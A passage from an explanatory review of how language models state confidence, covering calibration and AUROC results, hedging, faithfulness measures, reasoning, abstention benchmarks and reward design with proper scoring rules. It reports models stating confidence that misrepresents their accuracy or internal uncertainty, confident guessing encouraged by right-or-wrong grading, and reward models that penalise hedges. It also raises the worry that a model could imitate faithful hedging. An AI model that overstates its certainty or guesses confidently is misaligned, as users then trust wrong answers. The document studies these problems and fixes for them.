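| Second set: ECE | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
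| Third set: AUROC | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Third set: ECE | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the best calibrated in all three sets. But in the third set it had the lowest AUROC. When one of its wrong answers was paired with a right one, the wrong answer had the higher stated confidence about a third of the time, counting ties as half. Qwen3.5 397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, ranked its answers slightly better, although its calibration error was about four times as large. Sonnet is the better choice for a reader who takes stated confidence literally, but someone who can correct for Qwen's inflated confidence might prefer Qwen.

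Stated confidence also compares well with agreement across ten samples, which takes more compute to measure. In the first set, the three models' stated numbers had a higher AUROC than agreement, which scored between 0.73 and 0.79. For the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreement was still slightly ahead, at 0.81 versus 0.79. An application with access only to text may therefore lose less than it once did by relying on the model's stated number.

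### Hedges, numbers and the wording of the request

Most people don't ask a chatbot for a percentage, so its hedges matter at least as much as any percentages it gives. To score hedges, Tao and colleagues had four models write sentences at five levels of confidence, then had crowd workers rate how confident 10,000 of the sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. They trained a small program to predict the average rating. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5.

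They used this program to compare three kinds of request. One simply asked the question, another told the model to hedge when uncertain, and the third asked for a numerical confidence. On SimpleQA, they found the following AUROC values, with expected calibration error in brackets:

| Model | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, told to hedge | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 (0.47) | 0.53 (0.47) | 0.72 (0.43) |
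| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 (0.48) | 0.81 (0.34) | 0.81 (0.29) |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 (0.61) | 0.80 (0.33) | 0.84 (0.36) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 (0.54) | 0.82 (0.20) | 0.49 (0.49) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 (0.58) | 0.57 (0.43) | 0.56 (0.68) |

With a plain question, GPT-5's wording separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Telling it to hedge hardly helped, but asking for a number did. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were very informative once the prompt asked for them, but its numbers were useless. Results for one form of expression are therefore weak evidence about another, even within the same model. GPT-5's two smaller versions did better than GPT-5 itself, so larger models don't always do better.

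These AUROC values count a refusal as zero confidence, so they may partly reflect how well the model chose which questions to refuse. The calibration errors exclude refusals. Converting words to numbers also hides differences in how readers interpret the same hedge.

Part of the difficulty may be choosing words for a probability the model already has. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions about events such as floods, cancer and allergic reactions. For each prediction, the model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and a second phrase for how uncertain the prediction was. The researchers counted how often a model contradicted itself, for instance by using "likely" for a lower probability than one it had called "unlikely". They also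 deducted points for unused phrases.

The nine models usually described the same prediction the same way each time, but their descriptions matched the numbers poorly, especially for uncertainty. Giving them the exact summary figures didn't solve the problem. Most were small open models, but one was GPT-5.4. The test suggests that putting a good internal estimate into words could add errors, although it didn't involve the models' confidence in their own answers.

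### What reasoning adds

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and several studies have found that this makes their stated confidence more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) attributes the advantage to "slow thinking", in which a model tries alternatives, checks its answer and backtracks. If a model tries three approaches and gets three different results, the text it has already produced contains grounds for stating lower confidence.

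Tao and colleagues compared GPT-5's lowest reasoning setting with the default, which adds about 1,000 tokens per question. The model's hedges and numerical confidence estimates both improved with more reasoning. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort (0.121). Brier scores also improve when a model gets more answers right, so these figures can't show how much of the gain came from better self-assessment.

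Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found that training on examples of reasoning improved calibration on reasoning tasks, and that reinforcement learning improved it further. But on factual questions, the reasoning models wrote "I don't know" significantly less often, and the paper describes small models as having become worse at recognizing the limits of their knowledge. This may be because a model can check a calculation by redoing it, but thinking longer won't help it name the television station that first aired a show if it never learned that. Models also expressed more confidence when their reasoning was shorter.

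In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng's group collected these confidence scores in a separate step. After the model gave a solution, they showed it the problem and solution again and asked it to reflect on them and give a confidence score. Ordinary chatbot users don't do this, so the results may be better than what they normally get.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested models that answered a question, stated their confidence and then decided whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence tracked that decision more closely than it tracked whether the answer was right, including in reasoning models. A score based on token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in non-reasoning models, but stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons in reasoning models. The paper suggests that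 this is partly because a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its whole chain of reasoning, so the probability of the final answer token captures less of it.

### Declining to answer

Some of the best-known figures on model reliability don't measure stated confidence. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions. A model that declines 30% of questions and states 99% confidence in all its other answers could do well on this measure and still be badly calibrated.

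Scores have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, and the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, still scored 54. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

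Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a lower overall score of 46. The overall score appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22% of the questions and rarely declined to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%, and it declined to answer most of the rest. Carbon would be safer for a user who can't check the answers, though someone who checks them all might prefer Fable.

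Developers can get more right answers from a model by accepting more wrong ones, or the reverse, without making it better at telling which of its answers are right. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it has to answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Yona and colleagues describe the same trade-off in 2025 results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Most leading models seldom declined and made many errors, those that declined more often lost some right answers, and no model came close to both avoiding errors and keeping its right answers.

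### Is discrimination the bottleneck?

Yona and colleagues argue that developers have reduced factual errors mainly by encoding more facts in models, and much less by making models better at detecting gaps in what they have learned. They conjecture that detecting these gaps is inherently difficult, because a model may not contain the information needed to separate all its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

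In the simulation, reducing errors from 25% to 5% means losing 52% of the model's right answers when its AUROC is 0.71. The loss is about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95. Better calibration alone wouldn't help, since the simulated model is already well calibrated.

Published AUROC values on realistic factual questions reportedly cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, but many come from older models and from signals other than stated confidence. One cited value, an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, is for semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and calculates how widely they vary. The other cited values are at most 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o mini when writing biographies.

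Newer measurements of stated confidence mostly support the claim. Of the nine AUROC values for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5 397B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rounded to two decimal places, six are within the range and three are below it. *Confidence Comes from Experience* also shows that calibration is the easier property to fix. In the first set of results, one of its own methods reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's calibration error from 0.076 to 0.019 but raised AUROC only from 0.81 to 0.83. The paper does not highlight the best calibration errors in its other two sets, because some methods that adjust scores using known answers reach near-zero error by flattening the scores. Model A's constant "60%" is an extreme case of flattened scores.

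AUROC can also overstate how well a model's confidence predicts correctness when a test mixes easy and hard subjects. Suppose a model answers 50 arithmetic questions with 90% confidence each and gets 45 right, then answers 50 obscure history questions with 20% confidence each and gets 10 right. Its overall AUROC is about 0.85, at the top of the published range. Within either subject it is 0.5, so someone who asks only about history couldn't use the stated confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be right.

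A low AUROC doesn't prove that a model lacks the information to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. When Tao and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge, the AUROC of its hedges rose from 0.62 to 0.82, even though the instruction gave it no new facts. At least some of the original shortfall therefore came from how the model expressed its uncertainty. Even with the better prompt, though, its AUROC was well short of 0.95.

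Gemini 4 Carbon's refusals are a harder case for the conjecture. Artificial Analysis doesn't report what the model would have answered when it declined, so any comparison with the simulation depends on a guess. If one-fifth of the withheld answers would have been right, the model's choice to answer or decline has an AUROC of about 0.88, and it withheld only about 11% of its right answers to keep its errors to around 5% of all questions. If two-fifths would have been right, the figures are about 0.81 and 20%. Both 11% and 20% are well below the 52% in the simulation, which suggests that an AUROC of 0.71 is too pessimistic for the best current models, at least when they decide whether to answer.

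Yona and colleagues propose that models give their doubtful answers and mark them as doubtful, rather than withhold them, so that users don't lose the ones that are right. With an AUROC of 0.75, though, a randomly chosen wrong answer will still be stated with more confidence than a randomly chosen right one about a quarter of the time. Someone with an hour to check a report can use the model's stated confidence to decide where to start, but would be unwise to skip an important claim just because the model sounded sure of it.

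## Does stated confidence report the model's own uncertainty?

A model's stated confidence can predict whether its answers are correct without reflecting the model's own uncertainty. Suppose a model wrote "90%" on every question about capital cities and "40%" on every question about obscure television shows. Its right answers would tend to get the higher number, but anyone who read the questions could have produced the same numbers. In the signaling models, the sender has private information to reveal, as Sally does about her own ability, but a chatbot may have less of it.

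### What a model can know that an outsider can't

Researchers test whether a model has private information about its own mistakes by checking whether it predicts them better than another model does. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (*Generalized Correctness Models*, 2025) trained two open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from a question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly itself. Xiao and colleagues then trained a much smaller model on the past results of eight models. Its AUROC on Llama's answers was 0.265 higher than that of Llama's own confidence.

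Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that this kind of comparison can hide private information, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. A sign that a question is easy for Qwen is probably a sign that it is easy for Llama too. Pairs of the three small open models they tested were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict correctness from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the question). They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a probe of the model's own activations beat probes of the other models by about 5%. In mathematics it had no advantage.

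This difference makes sense if the private information is about memory. Whether a model has stored a particular fact depends on its training, while the difficulty of a calculation can be judged from the problem. So models seem to have a little private information about their factual answers.

A model's stated confidence doesn't necessarily reflect its internal information about its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes on a small Qwen model and could predict both its accuracy and its stated confidence from its activations. But the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity, so the stated confidence seemed to be based on something other than the model's best internal evidence of accuracy. The gap is narrower in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, which studied a model trained to forecast events. The probe and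 the stated probability had almost the same AUROC, about 0.76, but the probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability.

Stated confidence also changes with factors that don't affect whether an answer is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave an answer higher confidence when the conversation presented it as the model's own than when it came from the user. For some wrong answers, confidence rose from close to 0% to up to 60% when the answer was presented as the model's instead of the user's.

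Stated confidence also reflects a model's habits. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six models the narrow task in its title and found that stated confidence was a better guide to which model was answering than to whether the answer was right. DeepSeek V4 averaged 88% and hardly varied, much like Model A, which always said "60%". Gemini 3.1 Pro and two others were more confident when they were wrong. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right, with a correlation of 0.12.

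### Asking the same question again

Yona and colleagues define faithfulness in a testable way. The uncertainty a model expresses about an answer should match how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured this in 16 models. For each response, a second model picks out the separate assertions and rates how decisively the response words each one, from 0 to 1. The researchers then ask the original question 20 more times and calculate how far the new responses support each assertion. For a response with $N$ assertions, the faithfulness score is:

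$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{decisiveness}_n - \text{agreement}_n\bigr|$$

One of their examples is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which makes two assertions. The sentence states the first without hedging, so if every new response agrees that Obama is an American politician, the gap is 0. If "possibly" rates 0.4 for decisiveness and 90% of the new responses support 1961, the second gap is 0.5. The average gap is 0.25, so the response scores 0.75, losing points because it sounds less sure of the birth year than the model's behavior warrants.

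To score a model on a whole set of questions, the researchers group responses by level of agreement and give each level equal weight. Otherwise, a model that nearly always repeated itself could score well by always sounding certain. Under equal weighting, such a model scores about 0.5, because its wording fits the answers it repeats but greatly overstates its confidence in the others.

Each of the 16 models, which included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models of various sizes, answered 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. With no instruction about uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. They mostly wrote decisive answers, even when they contradicted themselves from one run to the next. Four simple requests to express uncertainty were also tested, and with the best request for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

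Some techniques designed to improve calibration made faithfulness much worse. In one, the model lists relevant facts and reflects on them before giving its confidence. That technique cut GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.21 on PopQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

### Prompting and training for faithfulness

MetaFaith is a method for writing better instructions. Its most effective version describes the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 20 such prompts so that the results wouldn't depend on one wording. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.57 with a simple request to 0.75, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 0.60 to about 0.73. The largest improvement in the study was 61%, and human judges preferred the new responses to those from a simple request 83% of the time.

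The description of the model as self-aware accounts for only part of the gain. Without that description but with the hedging examples, GPT-4o mini still scored 0.68 to 0.69, nearly two-thirds of the way from 0.57 to 0.75.

A model that worded every assertion with a decisiveness of 0.5 would also score 0.75, because it would be off by 0.25 on average across the levels of agreement. Its hedges would not indicate which answers it was likely to change. A rise from 0.57 to 0.75 could therefore come from more hedging in general, better-placed hedging or both.

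Training has produced higher scores. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had small open models attach a confidence score to every sentence they wrote. For each question, the model generates a group of responses, and the training algorithm uses agreement among them as the target for the confidence scores. The algorithm rewards responses for matching the target, and also for correctness, calibration and proper formatting.

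The metacognitive feedback adds another prediction. The model estimates what fraction of its confidence scores are close to their targets. If it predicts $P$ and the actual fraction is $G$, the accuracy of this self-assessment is:

$$Z = 1-(P-G)^2$$

Training favors faithful responses most strongly when the model also predicted how faithful they would be. When a response is more faithful than the group average, the algorithm multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by $1+Z$. For example, if half the model's scores are close to the target, the multiplier is 1.75 if the model predicted 100% and 2 if it correctly predicted 50%.

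| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.83 |

These faithfulness scores use a revised version of the measure and are averages over ten datasets. The training used only 2,000 PopQA questions, but the gains carried over to the other datasets, including mathematics. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a MetaFaith prompt. When another model converted the trained models' numbers into ordinary hedges, the scores stayed at 0.82 and 0.83.

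Faithfulness and calibration can conflict. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave Llama a better Brier score than metacognitive feedback did (0.20 compared with 0.26). This Brier score compares agreement with correctness, not stated confidence with correctness. For Qwen, metacognitive feedback did better on both faithfulness and calibration. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues consider the trade-off inherent and leave the choice to application developers.

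Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn to imitate faithful hedging. For instance, it might hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure name, without using any information about its own state. Good results on new datasets make this less likely but don't rule it out, because obscure names are a sign of difficulty in many datasets. A stricter test would be to change the model's internal state and check whether its wording changes to match.

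### What a hedge means to the model and to the reader

MetaFaith rates hedges as people would understand them. A model might instead use "perhaps" in its own consistent way, which readers could learn. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the agreement behind the sentences in which a model used it.

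Within a dataset, this average predicted values for new sentences with the same hedge fairly well, with typical errors between 0.08 and 0.16. On a different dataset, the errors were between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Someone who had learned what GPT-5's "probably" meant in one subject would often misread it in another. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the accuracy of answers given with each hedge was similarly unstable.

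For most models, whether the model hedged at all was fairly informative, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" was much less so. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rankings of hedges in different datasets had an average correlation of 0.86 when the absence of a hedge was counted as one of the expressions, and 0.39 when it was excluded. For Qwen3-32B, excluding it lowered the correlation from 0.88 to 0.27. One small model was unaffected.

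Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models, and in all four the differences in agreement from one hedge to another shrank by about 30% to 55%. This adds to the suspicion that such prompts work partly by making models hedge more, without helping them choose hedges that distinguish levels of uncertainty.

Even if a model used each uncertainty phrase consistently, that would not help readers who interpret the phrases differently. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared models' internal confidence, the confidence they express and the confidence people perceive in English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. They asked native speakers to read 560 hedged answers and give a range for how confident the AI seemed that each answer was right. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence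 into the least certain phrases than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less confidence into the most certain ones.

They then tested 23 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across ten samples, hedges, and stated numbers. Some models stated less than 25% confidence in their answers to four-option questions, where a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. Calibration was generally best in English.

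Asking for a hedge also changed the token probabilities that the hedge was supposed to report. Their calibration error rose from 0.11 to 0.28 when the model had to say how confident it was. On a smaller set of open-ended questions, both were poorly calibrated, with errors of 0.49 for hedges and 0.54 for token probabilities. All the models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for leading commercial models.

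### A number that summarizes the reasoning

The models in these experiments may have had little time to examine their own uncertainty. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked whether a model's stated confidence comes from an internal estimate or from the alternatives it has considered in writing. They gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and controlled how much it wrote before answering. If it stopped too early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

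When the model answered without reasoning, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.56, barely better than chance. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, it was 0.851. On questions that only required recalling a fact, the longer reasoning made the stated confidence more informative but did not make the answers more accurate.

They then gave the reasoning to a separate model, GPT-4o mini, which listed the candidate answers that came up and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to settle on each. DeepSeek was more likely to be wrong when these estimates were spread over several answers. The spread predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as that of DeepSeek's own confidence.

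Suppose a model is asked where the mathematician Charles Babbage was born. In its reasoning, it writes "Cambridge", then suggests London, then returns to Cambridge. A reader can see from this that the answer is doubtful. If the model then states "80%" confidence, it may just be summarizing that back-and-forth, much as an agreement rate summarizes repeated samples of a model's answer. If so, the number would still be useful to someone who sees only the final answer, but anyone who read the reasoning could estimate it as well as the model could.

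Podolak and Verma's experiment doesn't establish their further conclusion that the model has no hidden confidence it can access directly. They instructed DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so the text could contain explicit self-assessments as well as competing answers. The two models' scores were equally reliable overall, but their correlation was only 0.57, so the models often disagreed about which answers were doubtful. On factual questions, DeepSeek's confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 before it wrote any reasoning.

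*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also provides direct evidence of an internal estimate. It found that models automatically form a representation of confidence as they answer, before any request for a rating, and retrieve it later when they have to state a number. This held for reasoning models too, and the representation contained information that token probabilities did not. A model could start with a rough internal estimate and improve it by writing out alternatives. A separate reader of that text would then predict the final number fairly well but not perfectly.

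Even if a model has an internal estimate of its uncertainty, its wording may not reflect it. If training rewarded only confident wording, the model would omit hedges whether its estimated chance of being correct was high or low. The absence of a hedge is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is high.

### When a model repeats the same mistake

Suppose a chatbot names the wrong station for *To Serve and Protect* and repeats that answer in 20 further conversations. All its answers agree, so it would get a perfect faithfulness score of 1 for writing "I'm certain". It would score 0.6 for writing "60%", although the user would then be more likely to check the answer.

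Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes". They still count them as hallucinations, but think the remedy is to give the model more knowledge, because in these cases it has no internal uncertainty to express. They consider faithfulness a realistic goal because it depends only on information inside the model, whereas knowing whether an answer is true depends on the outside world. They compare a faithful model to a doctor who is sometimes wrong but can be trusted to distinguish a firm diagnosis from a guess.

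One objection is that the user asked about a television station, not about what the chatbot would say next time. If an honest signal has to track the quality the receiver cares about, a report of how consistently the chatbot answers is honest only to the extent that consistent answers tend to be correct.

How much this matters depends on how often a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, several times each. On 80 of them it always gives the same answer, and 72 of those answers are right. On the other 20 it repeats its answer about half the time, and ten answers are right. A faithful model would state 100% confidence on the 80 and 50% on the 20, while a calibrated model would state 90% and 50%. Both rank the answers the same way, and neither shows which eight of the 80 are wrong. A reader new to the faithful model would overestimate its accuracy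 on those 80 by 10 percentage points, but a reader who knows its record can correct for that.

The correction won't work for every subject, though. On questions about popular misconceptions, the same model might give the same answer each time a question is repeated, yet be right on only half the questions. Its "100%" would still be faithful, but a user who had learned to read it as 90% would trust the answers far too much.

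A better signal would require information that distinguishes the errors a model repeats from the truths it repeats, and researchers disagree about whether models have it. Ashuach and colleagues cite Chi and colleagues, who found that models' internal states look the same whether they recall a fact wrongly or correctly. If so, the chatbot has no doubt to report about the television station. But Ashuach and colleagues also cite Orgad and colleagues, who found that a model can encode the right answer internally while writing a wrong one. In that case, the faithfulness score would give a perfect score to a model whose wording left out internal evidence against its answer, because it counts only disagreement that appears in the model's responses.

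It is also unclear whether readers would benefit if stated confidence matched agreement more closely. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement and stated confidence had similar calibration errors, about 0.04 each, but agreement had more than twice the resolution, the part of the Brier score that reflects how much accuracy differs between low-confidence and high-confidence answers. The two measures were tested on different questions, so the comparison is only rough. If it holds, stated confidence that followed agreement would help readers more. But stated confidence has sometimes been better than agreement at separating right answers from wrong ones, as in one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training such a model to report agreement could remove information about whether its answers are right.

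Correctness is the right standard for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, and the repeated error shows why faithfulness can't replace it. But faithfulness is practical to check because nobody needs to know the right answer. A developer can therefore use agreement as a training target on questions that have no answer key. If a chatbot says "I'm certain" but names five different stations when asked again in five new conversations, the user knows that the statement was false. If it names the same station all five times, the user learns that it is consistent but still has to check whether the station is right.

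## Rewarding accurate confidence during training

During training, a chatbot's developer can lower the reward for false statements of confidence, such as an unwarranted "90% sure", which users have no way to penalize. But the usual rewards either ignore stated confidence or favor answers that sound certain.

### Why guessing pays

Many tests and training tasks give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that "I don't know" is never the best response under such grading. If someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday, "I don't know" scores 0, but a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring 1.

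Some of these guesses are bound to be wrong. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and it can't reliably learn facts that appear there only once. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach the model to decline those questions, but not if declining scores the same as a mistake.

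Right-or-wrong grading also affects which models look best. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors, but this grading ranks it below o4-mini because its accuracy is slightly lower. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

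Developers who judge models by these scores may reject useful safeguards. Kalai and colleagues tested one such safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would see only the loss.

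### Reward models that dislike hedging

Unlike right-or-wrong grading, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), another common form of training, takes account of how confident an answer sounds. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training then pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

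In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on pairs of identical responses, one labeled with a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) and the other with a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the high-confidence version, even when the response was poor. They also found that language models' own confidence scores on common-sense questions varied widely before RLHF but were mostly near the top of the scale afterward.

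Reward models also penalize hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), plain statements got an average reward of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with phrases expressing certainty and −1.86 for hedged statements. The human comparisons showed a bias against hedges too, but none in favor of emphatic certainty. Training on such scores would therefore teach a model to omit hedges more than to claim certainty.

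The problem persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on a major benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. Their accuracy at picking a right answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. These were open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and leading companies may use better ones.

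A language model trained on such rewards is like Sally when she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability. It gets a higher reward for sounding more confident, whether or not its answer is right.

Reward models can be repaired in several ways. Fein and colleagues found a pattern in reward models' activations that corresponded to hedging and removed it. Afterwards, the reward models tended to prefer direct wording on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged wording where they couldn't. Leng and colleagues trained reward models to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. When a small Llama model was trained with these reward models, its calibration error on school math problems was 6.4 percentage points lower than after standard RLHF, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

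Leng and colleagues also tried a method that leaves the reward model unchanged. The reward model scores each response without its confidence statement, and the method compares that score with a running average. Stating high confidence earns a bonus if the response is better than average and a penalty if it is worse. This method needs no answer key, but the bonus is proportional to the stated confidence. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% when a response's expected score is above the average and 0% when it is below, rather than an intermediate value such as 60%.

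### A reward that favors the true probability

The reward must be designed so that a model scores best on average by writing "60%" when its answer has a 60% chance of being right. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$. If the penalty is the distance between $q$ and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the average penalty is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. For an answer with a 60% chance, this equals $0.6 - 0.2q$, which is lowest when the model writes "100%".

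Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, solves this problem:

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on what the model writes, and the one before it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. This is why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, gives $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. With either rule, the trainer only has to mark each answer right or wrong, without knowing the true probability, because a model that misstates its chances will score worse on average.

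Damani and colleagues add the Brier score to the usual reward for being right. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$. The average is:

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
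|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Going from 60% to 90% gains 0.15 if the answer is right but loses 0.45 if it is wrong.

The model earns the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability. When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$. If one television station has a 60% chance of being the right answer and another has a 30% chance, naming the first earns 0.36 on average and naming the second earns 0.09.

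### What the reward achieved

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs for two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. The model had to reason about the question, give an answer, analyze its uncertainty and then state its confidence as a number.

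| | Before training | Ordinary right-or-wrong reward | Damani and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Unfamiliar tasks: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Unfamiliar tasks: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

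The model trained with the ordinary reward got the results we would expect if it wrote "100%" on every question. On HotpotQA and the unfamiliar tasks, its AUROC was 0.50 and its calibration error matched its error rate. The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with little change in accuracy.

The unfamiliar tasks came from six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. On these, the trained model's calibration error was less than half the ordinary model's, but seven times its own error on HotpotQA. Its AUROC hardly fell, so it could still rank correct answers above incorrect ones about as well.

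Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyze its uncertainty. When the trained model skipped the analysis, its calibration error was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere. When the ordinary model was told to analyze its uncertainty, its errors were still 0.34 and 0.39.

Damani and colleagues also checked for contradictions. If a model names one station with 70% confidence on one run and a different station with 60% on the next, its probabilities add up to 130%, although at most one of the answers can be right. On HotpotQA, the trained model's totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar tasks they were often higher, though closer to 100% than the ordinary model's.

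The result holds for other models, but accuracy sometimes falls further. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three small models on math problems with the same reward. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, calibration error on unfamiliar tasks fell from 0.50 to 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.48 to 0.22 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.53 to 0.28 for a Llama reasoning model. Accuracy on math problems fell by 2.0, 0.6 and 7.4 percentage points respectively.

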